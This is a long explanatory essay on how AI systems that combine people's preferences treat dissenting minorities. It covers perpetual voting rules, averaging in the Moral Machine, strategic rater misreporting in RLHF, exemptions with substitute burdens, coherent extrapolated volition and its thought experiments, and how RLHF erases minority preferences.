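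Other theorists changed the definition of a right. Suzumura credits Robert Nozick with the idea that having a right means being free to choose your own action, not being able to dictate which of two outcomes the group ranks higher. Geist gives an example from later work in this tradition. A conformist and a nonconformist each pick a white or blue shirt without knowing what the other will wear. The conformist most wants them both in white, and least wants to be in white while the other is in blue. Both men play safe, so the conformist picks blue and the nonconformist picks white. Since the nonconformist is in white, the conformist would rather have worn white too. By Sen's definition, the result violates the conformist's right, even though nobody interfered with his choice.

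The newer definition suits AI systems better, because it is easier to give someone control over a setting than over a result. It still conflicts with unanimity, because Ruth and Karl can each choose freely and end up with an arrangement that both like less than the reverse.

### Taking turns instead of opting out

Rights don't help a persistent minority when a decision has to be the same for everyone, but the minority could be allowed to get its way some of the time. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) studies voting rules that use past decisions to give more weight to people who have been losing.

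One of the two rules that Lackner recommends is Perpetual Consensus. Everyone starts with a weight of 1. In each round, people approve one or more options, and the option whose supporters have the highest total weight wins. The weights then change:

- A person who did not support the winner gains 1.
- A person who supported the winner gains 1 and pays n/m, where n is the size of the whole group and m is the number of supporters sharing the bill.

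People whose weight has fallen to zero or below don't count in that round and lose no weight. Each win reduces the winners' combined weight by n, split equally among them, so members of a small group each lose more weight per win than members of a large one.

In a group of 100 where the same sixty members always disagree with the other forty, the rule counts a win by the sixty as 100/60, or about 1.67, against each of them, and a win by the forty as 2.5 against each of them.

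| Round | Weight of each of the sixty | Weight of each of the forty | Total weights | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 60 to 40 | the sixty |
| 2 | 0.33 | 2 | 20 to 80 | the forty |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 80 to 20 | the sixty |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 40 to 60 | the forty |
| 5 | 1.67 | 0 | 100 to 0 | the sixty |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 60 to 40 | the sixty |

After five rounds everyone is back at 1 and the pattern repeats, so the forty win four votes in ten.

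A simpler rule would add 1 to a person's weight whenever she loses and leave the winners' weights alone. This works fairly well with a 60–40 split, but it can fail a smaller minority completely. If the group splits 60, 30 and 10 over three options, the ten never win, because the thirty also gain weight whenever they lose, so one of the two larger groups always stays ahead. Lackner and Maly (2021), in a later paper also called *Perpetual Voting*, prove that no rule that raises weights after losses but never lowers them after wins can be proportional, even in very simple cases. Perpetual Consensus would give the three groups six, three and one of every ten decisions.

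Its main weakness is that it treats every decision as equally important. Suppose nine of the region's votes are about opening hours and the colour of the ambulances, and one is about whether the AI may decide to withdraw life support. If that vote comes first, the forty lose it, and the rule compensates them with wins on the minor matters. The people who set the agenda could make this worse by holding the important vote back until round 5, when the forty have just won twice and have no weight left. Lackner's rule does guard against padding the agenda with votes that everyone agrees on, since these don't change the weights relative to one another, but it doesn't guard against padding it with trivial votes on which people disagree.

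Lackner warns that fairness to every voter may not be the right aim in high-stakes politics, and leaves to future work the idea of letting people win the decisions they consider critical in exchange for yielding on others. An existing scheme called storable votes comes closer to this, because voters can save votes for the issues they care about most. But Lackner notes that it requires minorities to save and use their votes strategically to get their fair share. The majority can also save votes for a big decision if it cares about that decision too.

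Proportional rules also do less for individuals than for groups. Take ten yes-or-no decisions and 1,024 people, one for each possible pattern of ten answers. Whatever the group decides, one person disagrees with all ten results, even though half the group agreed with her on each decision. Lackner uses this construction to show that no rule can guarantee each individual her proportional share. Perpetual Consensus limits losing streaks, but the limit Lackner proves for a group of 100 is more than 2,500 decisions. Perpetual Reset, which returns a person's weight to 1 whenever she wins, lowers the limit to 198 decisions but is not proportional. If a lone dissenter has an urgent objection to something divisible, an exemption helps her far more than either rule.

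A voter can also gain influence by misreporting her preference. In round 1 above, one of the sixty could pretend to side with the forty. Her side would still win, 59 to 41, but she would enter round 2 with a weight of 2, while her honest allies would have about 0.3. Lackner calls this the free-rider effect and says it is inherent in the idea of fairness over time. If enough of the sixty tried it at once, their side would lose the vote.

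### Averaging moral preferences

Dishonest reports can do much more damage when a system averages people's values. The best-known proposal of this kind came out of the Moral Machine, a website that showed people pairs of accidents involving a self-driving car and asked which they would prefer. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used more than 18 million of these comparisons, from 1.3 million people. It represented each person's values as a vector, a list of the weights they give to features such as the number of people saved or their ages. It then averaged the vectors to get a single set of values that a car could apply to new dilemmas.

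Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked what this averaging would do to a minority. In their model, a minority makes up a share α of the population, with α below one half, and everyone within each group has the same values. Only the direction of a vector matters, because doubling every weight leaves all the choices unchanged. If the majority reports the vector A and the minority reports D, each scaled to length 1, the system uses the direction of

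(1 − α)A + αD.

The outcome of interest is how often the minority gets its way in the cases where the two groups disagree.

Even when everyone is honest, the minority gets less than its share. With α at 0.4, it gets about 37 percent of the disputed cases if the two vectors are at right angles, meaning that the groups care about unrelated things. Its share drops as the groups' values become more opposed, to 26 percent at an angle of 150 degrees and 11 percent at 170 degrees. Averaging therefore gives the smallest share to strongly opposed minorities, which are the ones that might want an opt-out.

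Strategic reporting makes things worse for the minority. Suppose the majority, sixty percent of the population, cares only about saving as many people as possible, and the other forty percent cares only about saving the young. The majority can falsely claim that it also favours saving the old. If it reports a weight of −0.67 on youth, it cancels the minority's preference for the young, since 0.6 × 0.67 ≈ 0.4, and only the concern for numbers is left. The minority's share of the disputed cases falls from 37 percent to zero, and in this example it can't do better by lying too.

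Feffer and colleagues prove this in general. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can respond with a report that makes the average exactly match its own true values. In an equilibrium, where neither group could gain by changing its report, the majority wins every disputed case. An equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups' true values is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)), which is about 138° when α is 0.4. Otherwise, one of the groups can always gain by changing its report, and the model doesn't determine the outcome.

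The paper argues informally that the members of each group need not conspire. They do need to know how large the groups are and what the average is likely to be, and people answering questions on a website usually don't know either. The model also lets people report their vectors directly instead of answering one dilemma at a time. It therefore shows what could happen if people had a strong reason to game the system, but provides little evidence about whether Moral Machine users did.

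One alternative they consider is taking the median of each weight separately. No individual can gain by lying under this method, but the majority wins every disputed case even when everyone is honest, so it is arguably worse for the minority than averaging. They also consider random dictatorship, in which the system picks one person at random and adopts that person's values. Nobody has a reason to lie, and a 40 percent minority has a 40 percent chance of getting its way. But a car maker would probably draw once and keep the result, so the minority would have a 60 percent chance of losing every dispute for as long as the cars are on the road. Drawing someone new for each decision would reduce the minority's chance of ten straight losses to about 0.6 percent, but it would make the car's behaviour erratic. In Lackner's simulations of 20 voters making 20 decisions, a similar lottery gave people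 their proportional share less reliably than most of the perpetual voting rules did.

Chatbot training has the same weakness. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that in the worst case a single dishonest rater can ruin the result of an existing training method by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about. They also prove that, with k raters, any method that makes honesty every rater's best policy can do k times worse than the best possible result. The reason goes back to a theorem by Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which implies that such a method must either always obey one rater or only choose between two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a compromise based on medians. Under extra assumptions, it leaves raters little to gain from lying and approaches the best average outcome as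 the numbers of raters and comparisons grow, but a good average outcome does not protect a persistent minority.

### Pretenders and substitute burdens

Exemptions encourage a different kind of dishonesty. In a hospital with 100 nurses, an AI scheduler gives everyone an equal share of a tiring procedure. Each share takes 10 units of a nurse's time and effort. Five nurses think the procedure is wrong, and each would give up 50 units to avoid it. The other 95 have no moral objection but would be happy to save the 10 units.

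If the hospital exempts anyone who says she objects and asks for nothing in return, a sincere objector gains 50 and a pretender gains 10, so everyone has a reason to sign the form. The work still has to be done, so each exemption adds to the load of the remaining nurses. With five exempt, each remaining nurse's share rises from 10 to about 10.5. With fifty exempt, it rises to 20, which doubles the gain from pretending. Honest nurses who were willing to do their part may start to feel foolish.

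Brian Leiter's doubts about whether officials can judge sincerity also apply to a hospital investigating each nurse's conscience. A substitute burden avoids the need to judge. Any nurse may skip the procedure if she takes on other work that is a burden of 10 to her, such as an extra night shift. The pretender avoids a burden of 10 and takes on another of 10, so in theory she is indifferent, and a slightly heavier burden or a tedious form should be enough to deter her. The sincere objector avoids a burden of 50 by taking on one of 10, so she is 40 better off. Any substitute burden between 10 and 50 separates the two kinds of nurse, and lighter burdens within that range are better for the objectors.

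The effect of the exemption on colleagues depends on what objectors have to do in return. If the night shift takes 10 units of work off the colleagues who cover the procedure, the exemption leaves them no worse off. Making objectors sit through a pointless course would equally deter people who only pretend to object, but colleagues would still have to cover the missing shares.

The hospital could instead charge a £100 fee and use it to pay for cover. For most of the nurses, £100 is worth about as much as the effort they save, but it matters much less to a nurse with a rich husband and much more to one who is behind on her rent.

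| | Would give to avoid the procedure | What the £100 fee costs her | Gain from opting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere objector, average means | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Pretender, average means | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Pretender, rich | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Sincere objector, poor | 50 | 60 | −10 |

With a fee, a rich nurse who only pretends to object buys her way out while a poor nurse who sincerely objects does the procedure against her conscience, the opposite of what the hospital wanted. Scaling the fee to income would help, as would asking for time instead of money, though a night shift is much harder on a single mother than on someone with no children. The scheduler could adjust the burden to each nurse's circumstances, but then nurses would have a reason to exaggerate their difficulties.

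Even among people with equal means, the burden measures how much someone wants to avoid the duty, not why. A squeamish nurse with no moral objection might accept a burden of up to 60 to avoid it, and any burden high enough to keep her in would also keep the objectors in. Leiter might not mind, since he sees no reason to rank religious conscience above other strong motives, but it should trouble anyone who thinks conscience deserves special protection. They should also worry about a nurse with a sincere but mild objection, who would accept a burden of only 18 to avoid the procedure. A burden of 10 lets her out, but if the hospital raised it to 20 to deter more pretenders, she would do the procedure against her conscience.

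Sometimes the objector also rejects the substitute. If the region charged the community of 3,000 a fee and spent it on the AI health service, some members would feel that they were paying for what they had refused to take part in. They would lose 10 in money and perhaps another 45 in guilt, and would be better off without the exemption. Sending the money to an ordinary clinic might solve that. Other duties have no adequate substitute. A person who refuses a vaccine can pay a fee or do extra work, but neither will stop her from passing on the disease once too few people around her are immune.

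## Thought experiments about a superintelligence that serves everyone

A nurse who hates her hospital's scheduler can resign, but nobody could leave a superintelligence that acted for all of humanity, and it could do almost anything to anyone. Nobody has yet run such a system, so arguments about how it would treat minorities rely on thought experiments. We can't learn from these what people would ask it to do, but we can use them to find sensible-looking rules that would lead to disaster if people asked for certain things. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave up a rule he had recommended because of one such thought experiment.

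### Coherent extrapolated volition and its safeguards

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV; Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, which is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision but not his volition, Yudkowsky's word for what Fred would want if he knew the facts. Extrapolating a person's volition means working out what she would want if she knew more, had longer to think and were more like the person she wishes she were. CEV would do this for everyone alive and act on the wishes they turned out to share.

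Extrapolating a person's wishes can remove a wish as well as correct one. Suppose Fred decides to kill a man and says it is to protect others. The AI looks into his mind and finds that he is acting out of hatred, which he thinks is never a reason to kill. If Fred felt less hatred, he would be horrified by the plan, so the AI leaves it out of his extrapolated volition.

One way CEV protects minorities is by acting only where people's volitions cohere, meaning that they broadly agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later encyclopedia-style page on the proposal, gives the example of people who nearly all want to avoid being turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent them from being turned into paperclips but not interfere with their choice of toppings. On matters that people can settle separately, this gives dissenters most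 of what an opt-out would.

The other protection is that the strength of a preference counts as well as the number of people who hold it. In Yudkowsky's example, a weak and confused preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. He also wanted it to be easier to block an action than to start one. If our distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor one for filling our lives with cheesecake now. Arbital applies the same idea to animals. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world run by a superintelligence, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

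Two days after drafting the rules on strength and blocking that protect minorities, Yudkowsky decided that they might not belong in the AI's starting program. If every change needed a compromise, people could hardly ever remove the compromise rule itself, so he wanted a large enough majority to be able to rewrite everything, which would include the minority's protections.

Yudkowsky admitted that if 80 percent of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. He called this "a real possibility". One questioner asked for inalienable rights that would give people power only over themselves. Yudkowsky refused to build them in because programmers who fixed rights in advance would be deciding humanity's future for it. He also guessed that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He expected humanity to add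 a bill of rights later. Until then, he would allow only an off switch, perhaps controlled by a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no.

### A check on a selfish majority

Arbital describes a fuller safeguard for a harder case, in which 90 percent of people would happily create artificial people and enslave them. Giving weight to strong objections doesn't help here, because the majority enjoys being masters so much that its wishes outweigh even a passionate minority's. Yudkowsky's answer has three stages:

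1. The AI works out everyone's CEV. It then works out the CEV of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed, and lets this second CEV approve or reject the first without amending it.
2. If the contributors reject it, the AI calculates a fallback. This still starts from everybody, but leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors vote on the fallback too.
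3. If they reject the fallback, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

The contributors have to judge whether each result is tolerable, and may not reject one in the hope of getting something better. Yudkowsky justifies the fallback as a kind of poetic justice, since someone who would disregard everyone else if he had the power can't easily complain when everyone else disregards that part of him.

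The check protects a minority only if the project's contributors belong to it or share its objection. The religious community of 3,000 that rejects AI medicine would almost certainly not help build a superintelligence, so it would get no vote on the result. The fallback removes only ruthless people's wishes, so it would keep those of a majority that wanted to force AI medicine on the community out of sincere concern for its health.

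### A narrow majority and a man with one wish

Thomas Cederborg, whose essays inspired the self-regarding veto, tests such proposals by assuming that the AI knows exactly what each person wants. If the outcome is still terrible, the problem must be how the proposal combines people's values. Yampolskiy (2019) makes a similar assumption in order to study how to combine values separately from how to learn them.

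*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a thought experiment in which 51 percent of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" if the AI hurt the other 49 percent as much as possible. If the AI follows the Condorcet criterion, a standard principle of voting theory, it must choose any option that beats every rival in a one-on-one vote. Hurting the minority wins every such vote by 51 to 49, so the AI does it.

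Real majorities rarely get the chance to crush nearly half the population, because trying would risk a civil war, and people who barely cared about the plan would drop it. A superintelligence could remove that risk. The Condorcet criterion is harmless enough for choosing a mayor, because courts, elections and the threat of revolt limit what the mayor can do.

An AI that counted strength of feeling would refuse. If each of the 51 gained 1 unit of welfare and each of the 49 lost 1,000, total welfare would fall by 48,949 units. But the AI would need a common scale for measuring different people's feelings, or anyone with extreme preferences could outweigh everyone else.

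Variance normalisation is one way to put people's preferences on a common scale. It represents each person's preferences as scores for the options, then rescales those scores so that their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 1. Because the AI adds up the scores only after rescaling them, nobody gains influence merely by writing down bigger numbers.

Cederborg's counterexample is Bob, who gives one option the top score and every other option the same bottom score. If there are N options, giving Bob's list a variance of 1 puts a gap of N/√(N − 1), or roughly √N, between his favourite and everything else. An ordinary person's scores might be spread evenly from best to worst. Her gap between best and worst is then about √12, or 3.5, however many options there are. Suppose M ordinary people all think Bob's favourite is the worst option, and all agree on the best. Bob still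 wins if

√N > √12 × M, which means N > 12M².

Ten people lose to Bob once there are more than about 1,200 options, and eight billion lose once there are about 8 × 10²⁰. A plan made up of just 70 yes-or-no choices has more possible versions than that. Bob might have such odd preferences because he will accept only one outcome, in which the AI immediately builds one exact successor and hands over control to it. Most people would be almost as happy with a world slightly different from their favorite.

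Cederborg points out that the method looks much safer in its original use, where one person weighs several moral theories to choose among a few actions. The AI's designers could shorten its list of options, but whoever drew up the list would have a lot of power. Bob is also a problem for anyone who wants strong objections to outweigh weak wishes, because nobody's objections look stronger than his on this scale.

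### The parliament

Arbital suggests handling disagreements with a parliament, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed for a person unsure which moral theory is right. In the CEV version, each person has a delegate who knows what she would want and bargains for her. The delegates have to negotiate as if, without a deal, one person chosen by lottery would decide everything (the "random-dictator baseline"), even though no lottery will be held.

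The baseline solves the problem of the narrow majority. The 51 percent have a strong reason to drop a plan they hardly care about, because there is a 49 percent chance that one of their victims will be in charge. Small minorities also get some bargaining power, because a group that everyone ignores will vote for whatever it likes best.

Unfortunately, it gives the most power to people who want to hurt others. Yudkowsky's illustration uses a scale on which an empty future is worth 0 to an ordinary person and heaven is worth 1. Suppose 1 percent of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, so it is worth −100. If everyone else would create heaven, the lottery is worth

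0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

An ordinary person's delegate would rather have nothing than face that lottery. The 1 percent can therefore demand that the AI use every resource in the universe as they wish in exchange for not creating a hell, and the other delegates will agree.

More generally, if a share p of people would create a hell h times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery has negative expected value for everyone else when h > (1 − p)/p.

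| People who would create a hell | How many times as bad as heaven is good it must be |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | more than 4 |
| 1 in 100 | more than 99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | more than 9,999 |
| 1 in 8 billion | more than about 8 billion |

The problem can therefore arise in a group of five friends if one of them is a sadist. A superintelligence, however, could make things much worse than any human tyrant could. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* imagines fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the greatest possible punishment, but who offer to settle for a lesser one. Suppose heaven is worth 1 to a heretic, the greatest punishment is worth −1,000, and the fanatics are 1 percent of the population. The lottery is then worth 0.99 − 10, or −9.01, so the heretics' delegates will accept any lesser punishment that is less than nine times as bad as heaven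 is good. In Cederborg's version, the AI creates a million billion minds for each heretic to care about and then tortures them. The heretics' delegates still accept, because the AI can think of something far worse.

The fanatics aren't bluffing. They really do want the hell, so a rule against empty threats wouldn't help.

In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the objection and called it a "more-than-sufficient reason" to abandon the random-dictator baseline. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV. He did not accept Cederborg's broader claim that every AI designed to do what a group wants is dangerous to the individuals in it. But dropping the baseline leaves another problem, because the 51 percent then no longer need to bargain.

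### Requiring that everyone gain

One proposed fix keeps the lottery but lets delegates vote only for actions that would leave nobody worse off than before, which rules out hell. Cederborg replies that, among billions of people, any action by a superintelligence would leave somebody worse off by their own standards, so the delegates would have nothing to vote for.

Even a superintelligence that does nothing can be worse, in someone's eyes, than having none. A believer might think that any power able to punish heretics has a duty to do so, and prefer no superintelligence to one that neglects this duty. She would accept only a superintelligence that punishes heretics, which would be worse for them. Such demands can conflict even when they are not hostile. Cederborg also imagines two people who each believe that a just power must rebuild an ancient temple, but who want different temples built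 from the same stones.

Some people with hostile preferences could be compensated for other people's gains. Suppose one fanatic and nine heretics have twenty new cakes to share, and the fanatic dislikes each cake a heretic gets as much as she likes getting one herself. If she takes eleven and each heretic takes one, she is two cakes ahead and each of them is one ahead. The rule fails if even one person would not accept any amount of compensation.

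Extrapolation might remove many of these preferences, but it might not remove all of them. Many people who want heretics punished have beliefs about God that can't all be true, and a lot of them might plausibly change their minds if they knew the truth. But Fred's wish to kill disappeared because he himself disapproved of hatred. A person who had thought it through, made no factual mistake and still approved of punishment would keep her wish, and one such person in eight billion is enough for the problem to remain. The programmers could keep adjusting the extrapolation until her wish disappeared, but then they would be choosing her values for her.

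If everyone could veto anything, few if any actions would go ahead, and the world would mostly stay as it is, including its injustices. A veto must be much narrower to be useful.

### Cederborg's veto

Cederborg would limit each person's say to preferences about herself. His modified parliament takes a preference about Steve into account only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- (i) it counts as concern for Steve's well-being;
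- (ii) Steve would approve of the AI's taking it into account.

The same rule protects everyone whose preferences the AI combines. The fanatics' wish to torture heretics fails both tests. Their delegates can therefore no longer threaten hell, so they have nothing to trade for the universe.

Cederborg illustrates how far this departs from serving a group with the example of Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it. Everyone else wants the AI to change him, and they agree about everything else. An AI that did what the group wanted would alter Dave's mind, while one that gave him a say over preferences about himself would leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that no AI can do both, and that a safe one must leave Dave alone. He considers having such a say necessary for safety, but not sufficient. Giving people this say avoids the contradiction in Sen's theorem because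 it doesn't guarantee anyone a particular result.

Condition (i) makes the protection weaker than a full self-regarding veto. Condition (ii) already lets in any preference Steve would approve of, so for competent adults, condition (i) adds only well-meant preferences that they wouldn't approve of. The region's majority could use it to press AI medicine on the 3,000 out of fear for their lives. A fanatic might even claim that pain now will save a heretic's soul. The AI would then have to decide what really counts as concern for well-being, and the heretic might not accept its decision.

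Condition (i) makes more sense for children. A six-month-old can't approve of anything, so without the condition the AI would have to ignore even her parents' wish that she be fed. But the condition also makes the AI count the hopes of any stranger who means well. When a mother in the community refuses AI treatment for her son and the neighbours want him to have it, both sides are concerned for his well-being, so the rule doesn't settle the dispute. The AI could instead ask what the boy would approve of, but Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that an infant's volition, extrapolated without help from adults, might not include growing into a human adult at all.

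It is also hard to say which preferences are about Steve. One example is the wish that nobody work on Sundays. If it counts as being about no specific person, the majority can get around the rule by wording its wishes about Steve generally. If it counts as being about each person separately, Steve can block it for himself while others accept it, which works well for Sunday closing. With a speed limit, the AI could distinguish concern for safety from meddling by asking whether others would still object if Steve's driving couldn't hurt anyone.

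The veto has a bigger gap when resources are shared. The minority can block a majority's wish that it go thirsty, because the veto covers preferences about the minority. But if the majority wants all the water for its own lakes, that preference is about lakes, so the minority can't block it and still goes thirsty. The veto therefore also needs a rule for dividing resources fairly, and people disagree about what shares are fair.

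The veto also wouldn't protect Yudkowsky's artificial slaves, because it covers only the people whose preferences the AI combines, and the slaves don't exist when the AI starts. Yampolskiy notes that some writers want CEV to include future people, potential people and animals. That would count the slaves' preferences, but it could also count those of every mind that anyone might create. The approach favored on Arbital is to start with living humans and let them decide whether to care about anyone else, so the slaves' fate would depend on the selfish majority.

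### Older proposals to ignore some preferences

Long before CEV, the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that adding up everyone's preferences was unfair unless some preferences were excluded. Harsanyi, a utilitarian, argued in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) for excluding antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. He thought that people belong to a moral community because they wish each other well, so the hostile part of a person has no claim on that community.

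In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin distinguished people's personal preferences, about what they get themselves, from their external preferences, about what others get. Suppose a town is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim support the pool because they admire swimmers. If the town counts their support, Dworkin argued, each swimmer's enjoyment counts once for her and again for her admirer. He therefore objected to counting external preferences, whether kind or cruel.

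The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that nobody is being counted twice. The swimmer and her admirer are two people with one preference each, and ignoring the admirer means counting him less than everyone else. Hart seems right about the arithmetic, but his reply doesn't settle whether the admirer should have a say in how the swimmer lives, which is the more important question for a minority.

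The three filters disagree in revealing ways when Ann objects to a preference about her:

| Preference | Harsanyi | Dworkin | Cederborg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann should suffer, because I hate her | ignore | ignore | ignore |
| Ann should suffer, because justice demands it | unclear | ignore | ignore |
| Ann should use the AI doctor for her own good | count | ignore | count |
| I should have the field that Ann wants | count | count | count |

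Harsanyi's rule might not exclude the preference of a fanatic who punishes heretics from a sense of duty, perhaps with regret, but the other two rules would. Dworkin's rule gives Ann the best protection against well-meaning neighbours, though none of the three helps her keep the field.

Dworkin thought that personal and external preferences were often too tangled for governments to sort one by one. For example, a white student may want white classmates for his own comfort, but only because he is prejudiced. Dworkin therefore favoured giving people rights against the kinds of decision that external preferences were likely to sway. An AI that could read people's motives might be able to filter out external preferences directly, but a minority would have to trust it to read those motives correctly. Someone claiming a right only has to show how she was treated, so she doesn't depend on that judgement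 about motives.

### Separate utopias

If each person could have a world of her own, an AI would have much less need to combine preferences. *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) suggests roughly this ("ELYSIUM" stands for "Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind"). Each person gets an AI advocate that works out what she would want and builds it for her, and people who like each other can pool their resources. A few rules apply everywhere, such as bans on unwanted torture and on using a utopia as a weapon.

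This proposal takes exit about as far as it can go, and it is more likely than Nozick's communities to give everyone somewhere good to live. Roko argues that it would also prevent most conflict, since people mainly fight with those around them and seldom pursue a vendetta across an ocean. Twenty years earlier, Yudkowsky had rejected starting from individual volitions. He worried that people could move from a collective system to an individual one but never back, because nobody would have the power to change the rules between the separate worlds. The programmers would therefore have to get those rules right the first time.

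Cederborg objects, in the comments on Roko's post, that the advocates would still have preferences about what happens to people outside their own utopias. In his example, Bob is not cruel this time, but he cares a great deal that the AI building his utopia is ethical, and he believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics such as Steve. Bob's advocate is not allowed to torture anyone or create a mind that doesn't consent, so it designs OldSteve, a version of Steve who thinks he has a duty to exist and who suffers horribly because of how his mind works. OldSteve consents enthusiastically and nobody tortures him, but Steve regards OldSteve as himself and would be appalled.

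Roko first replied that the AIs enforcing the rules should be as powerful as the advocates. But Cederborg had already assumed perfect enforcement, and the advocate hadn't broken any rules. Designers could ban this particular trick, but the advocate would be cleverer than they are and would look for another.

Roko then suggested that anyone could stop a computation in someone else's utopia by giving up as many resources as it used. Both sides' resources would be destroyed, making fighting so wasteful that people would prefer to negotiate. Cederborg answered that groups could still use this rule to destroy people they disliked. For example, if everyone starts with one unit of resources, ten people who need very little could spend nine units to wipe out nine people they dislike, and live on the remaining unit. A majority of 55 percent could spend 45 of its 55 units to destroy everything the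 other 45 percent owned. Roko thought that such a majority would have stopped anyone from building ELYSIUM. But the majority might care too little about the minority to fight over it beforehand, and still hurt it once they could do so without giving up anything they valued.

Roko proposed a "cosmic block" that would prevent Bob's advocate from knowing that Steve exists. If Bob already knew Steve, the AI would have to erase Bob's memories of Steve and of every conversation about him. Cederborg doubted that the AI could then still work out what Bob really wanted. He also expected the advocate to keep looking for heretics, and thought it could find clues to Steve in the people Steve had influenced. Roko conceded that even an advocate who didn't know about Steve might create and mistreat someone similar. He admitted that he had no fully satisfactory answer and saw no neat boundary between harm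 and consent when one person designs another to enjoy serving him.

Cederborg's veto would work better against Bob, because the advocate would have to drop its wish to punish Steve. But a newly created mind that resembled no particular person would have no veto either. Both proposals therefore need a separate rule about what kinds of mind anyone may create.

Ordinary children raise a similar problem. Roko cites an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about an imaginary archipelago of self-governing communities, in which every child must attend a class, taught by the central government, that describes the other communities and explains how to leave. The class would help a child whose parents had hidden the outside world from her, but not OldSteve, who would hear about the alternatives and still insist on staying.

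### People who refuse AI's benefits

ELYSIUM also does little for people who object to AI itself. The 3,000 could live in a world where every doctor is human, but an AI would have built that world and would police its borders.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worries in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about the good that AI could do, that the people who are worst at making decisions will "opt out of the very technologies that improve their decision-making". They would then make worse decisions, including refusing more help, and the gap between them and everyone else would keep growing until they might form a "dystopian underclass". Amodei doesn't propose forcing AI on anyone, and hopes that better public understanding of science will help.

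The loop is possible, but it depends on why people opt out. Someone may refuse because she can't judge the technology, or because she has judged it and disagrees about its risks or about what makes a good life. If we treat refusal as proof of bad judgment, we rule out the possibility that a dissenter has a good reason. People who use AI could also get caught in a loop. If they relied on it for more and more decisions, they might lose the ability to notice bad advice. A community that still made its own decisions would then be useful to them.

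How far the refusers fall behind also depends on what everyone else does. A person who won't use AI can still benefit from a drug that AI helped to discover, if her human doctor can prescribe it. She would be much worse off if employers, banks and welfare offices dealt only with AI assistants. *All Watched Over* (2026) points to another passage in Amodei's essay, where he very tentatively suggests that AI systems might one day decide how to distribute resources among people. In that economy, people who refused to deal with AI could be left without an income. A society could prevent much of this by keeping a human alternative for essential services, although someone would have to pay for the staff.

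Amodei's worry is hardest to answer if AI makes its users much better at reasoning and persuading. A community that refused AI might then lose every public argument as well as every vote, and its children would inherit the disadvantage without having chosen it. This is a good reason to make opting out easy to reverse, especially for the children, but a much weaker reason to overrule an adult who understands what she is giving up.

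## Experiments with AI systems that combine people's preferences

The superintelligences in these thought experiments already know what everyone wants, but today's developers have to infer it from ratings. A minority's preference can be lost in that process before anyone has decided how much it should count. Researchers have measured this loss and tested several ways to fix it. Others have used AI to draft statements and rules that a divided group might accept. Nearly all of this work tries to improve the collective outcome for dissenters rather than letting them opt out of it.

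### How pooled ratings erase a preference

Suppose people ask a chatbot about worrying symptoms. Of 100 raters, 80 prefer answer A, which is long and reassuring, and 20 prefer answer B, which is short and blunt. The usual way of training on pooled ratings, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), would handle their choices in three steps:

1. The developer pools the comparisons. A wins 80 percent of its contests with B.
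2. The developer fits a reward model, which gives every answer one score. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, says that a rater picks A over B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. A probability of 80 percent requires a gap of ln 4, or about 1.39.
3. Further training pushes the chatbot toward high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(kd), where k measures how hard the training pushes.

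Since e^d is 4 here, a chatbot that originally gave the two answers equally often ends up with odds of 4^k to 1.

| How hard training pushes (k) | Chance of answer A | Chance of answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 94% | 6% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The reward model still reflects the split, because its scores imply that one rater in five would choose B. The last step makes B disappear. When k is 1, the chatbot gives each answer as often as raters chose it. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that, under some simplifying assumptions, such a chatbot serves people exactly as well as one that draws a random rater for each question and copies her choice. Harder training destroys this rough proportionality. Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing "preference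 collapse" in their survey of the field.

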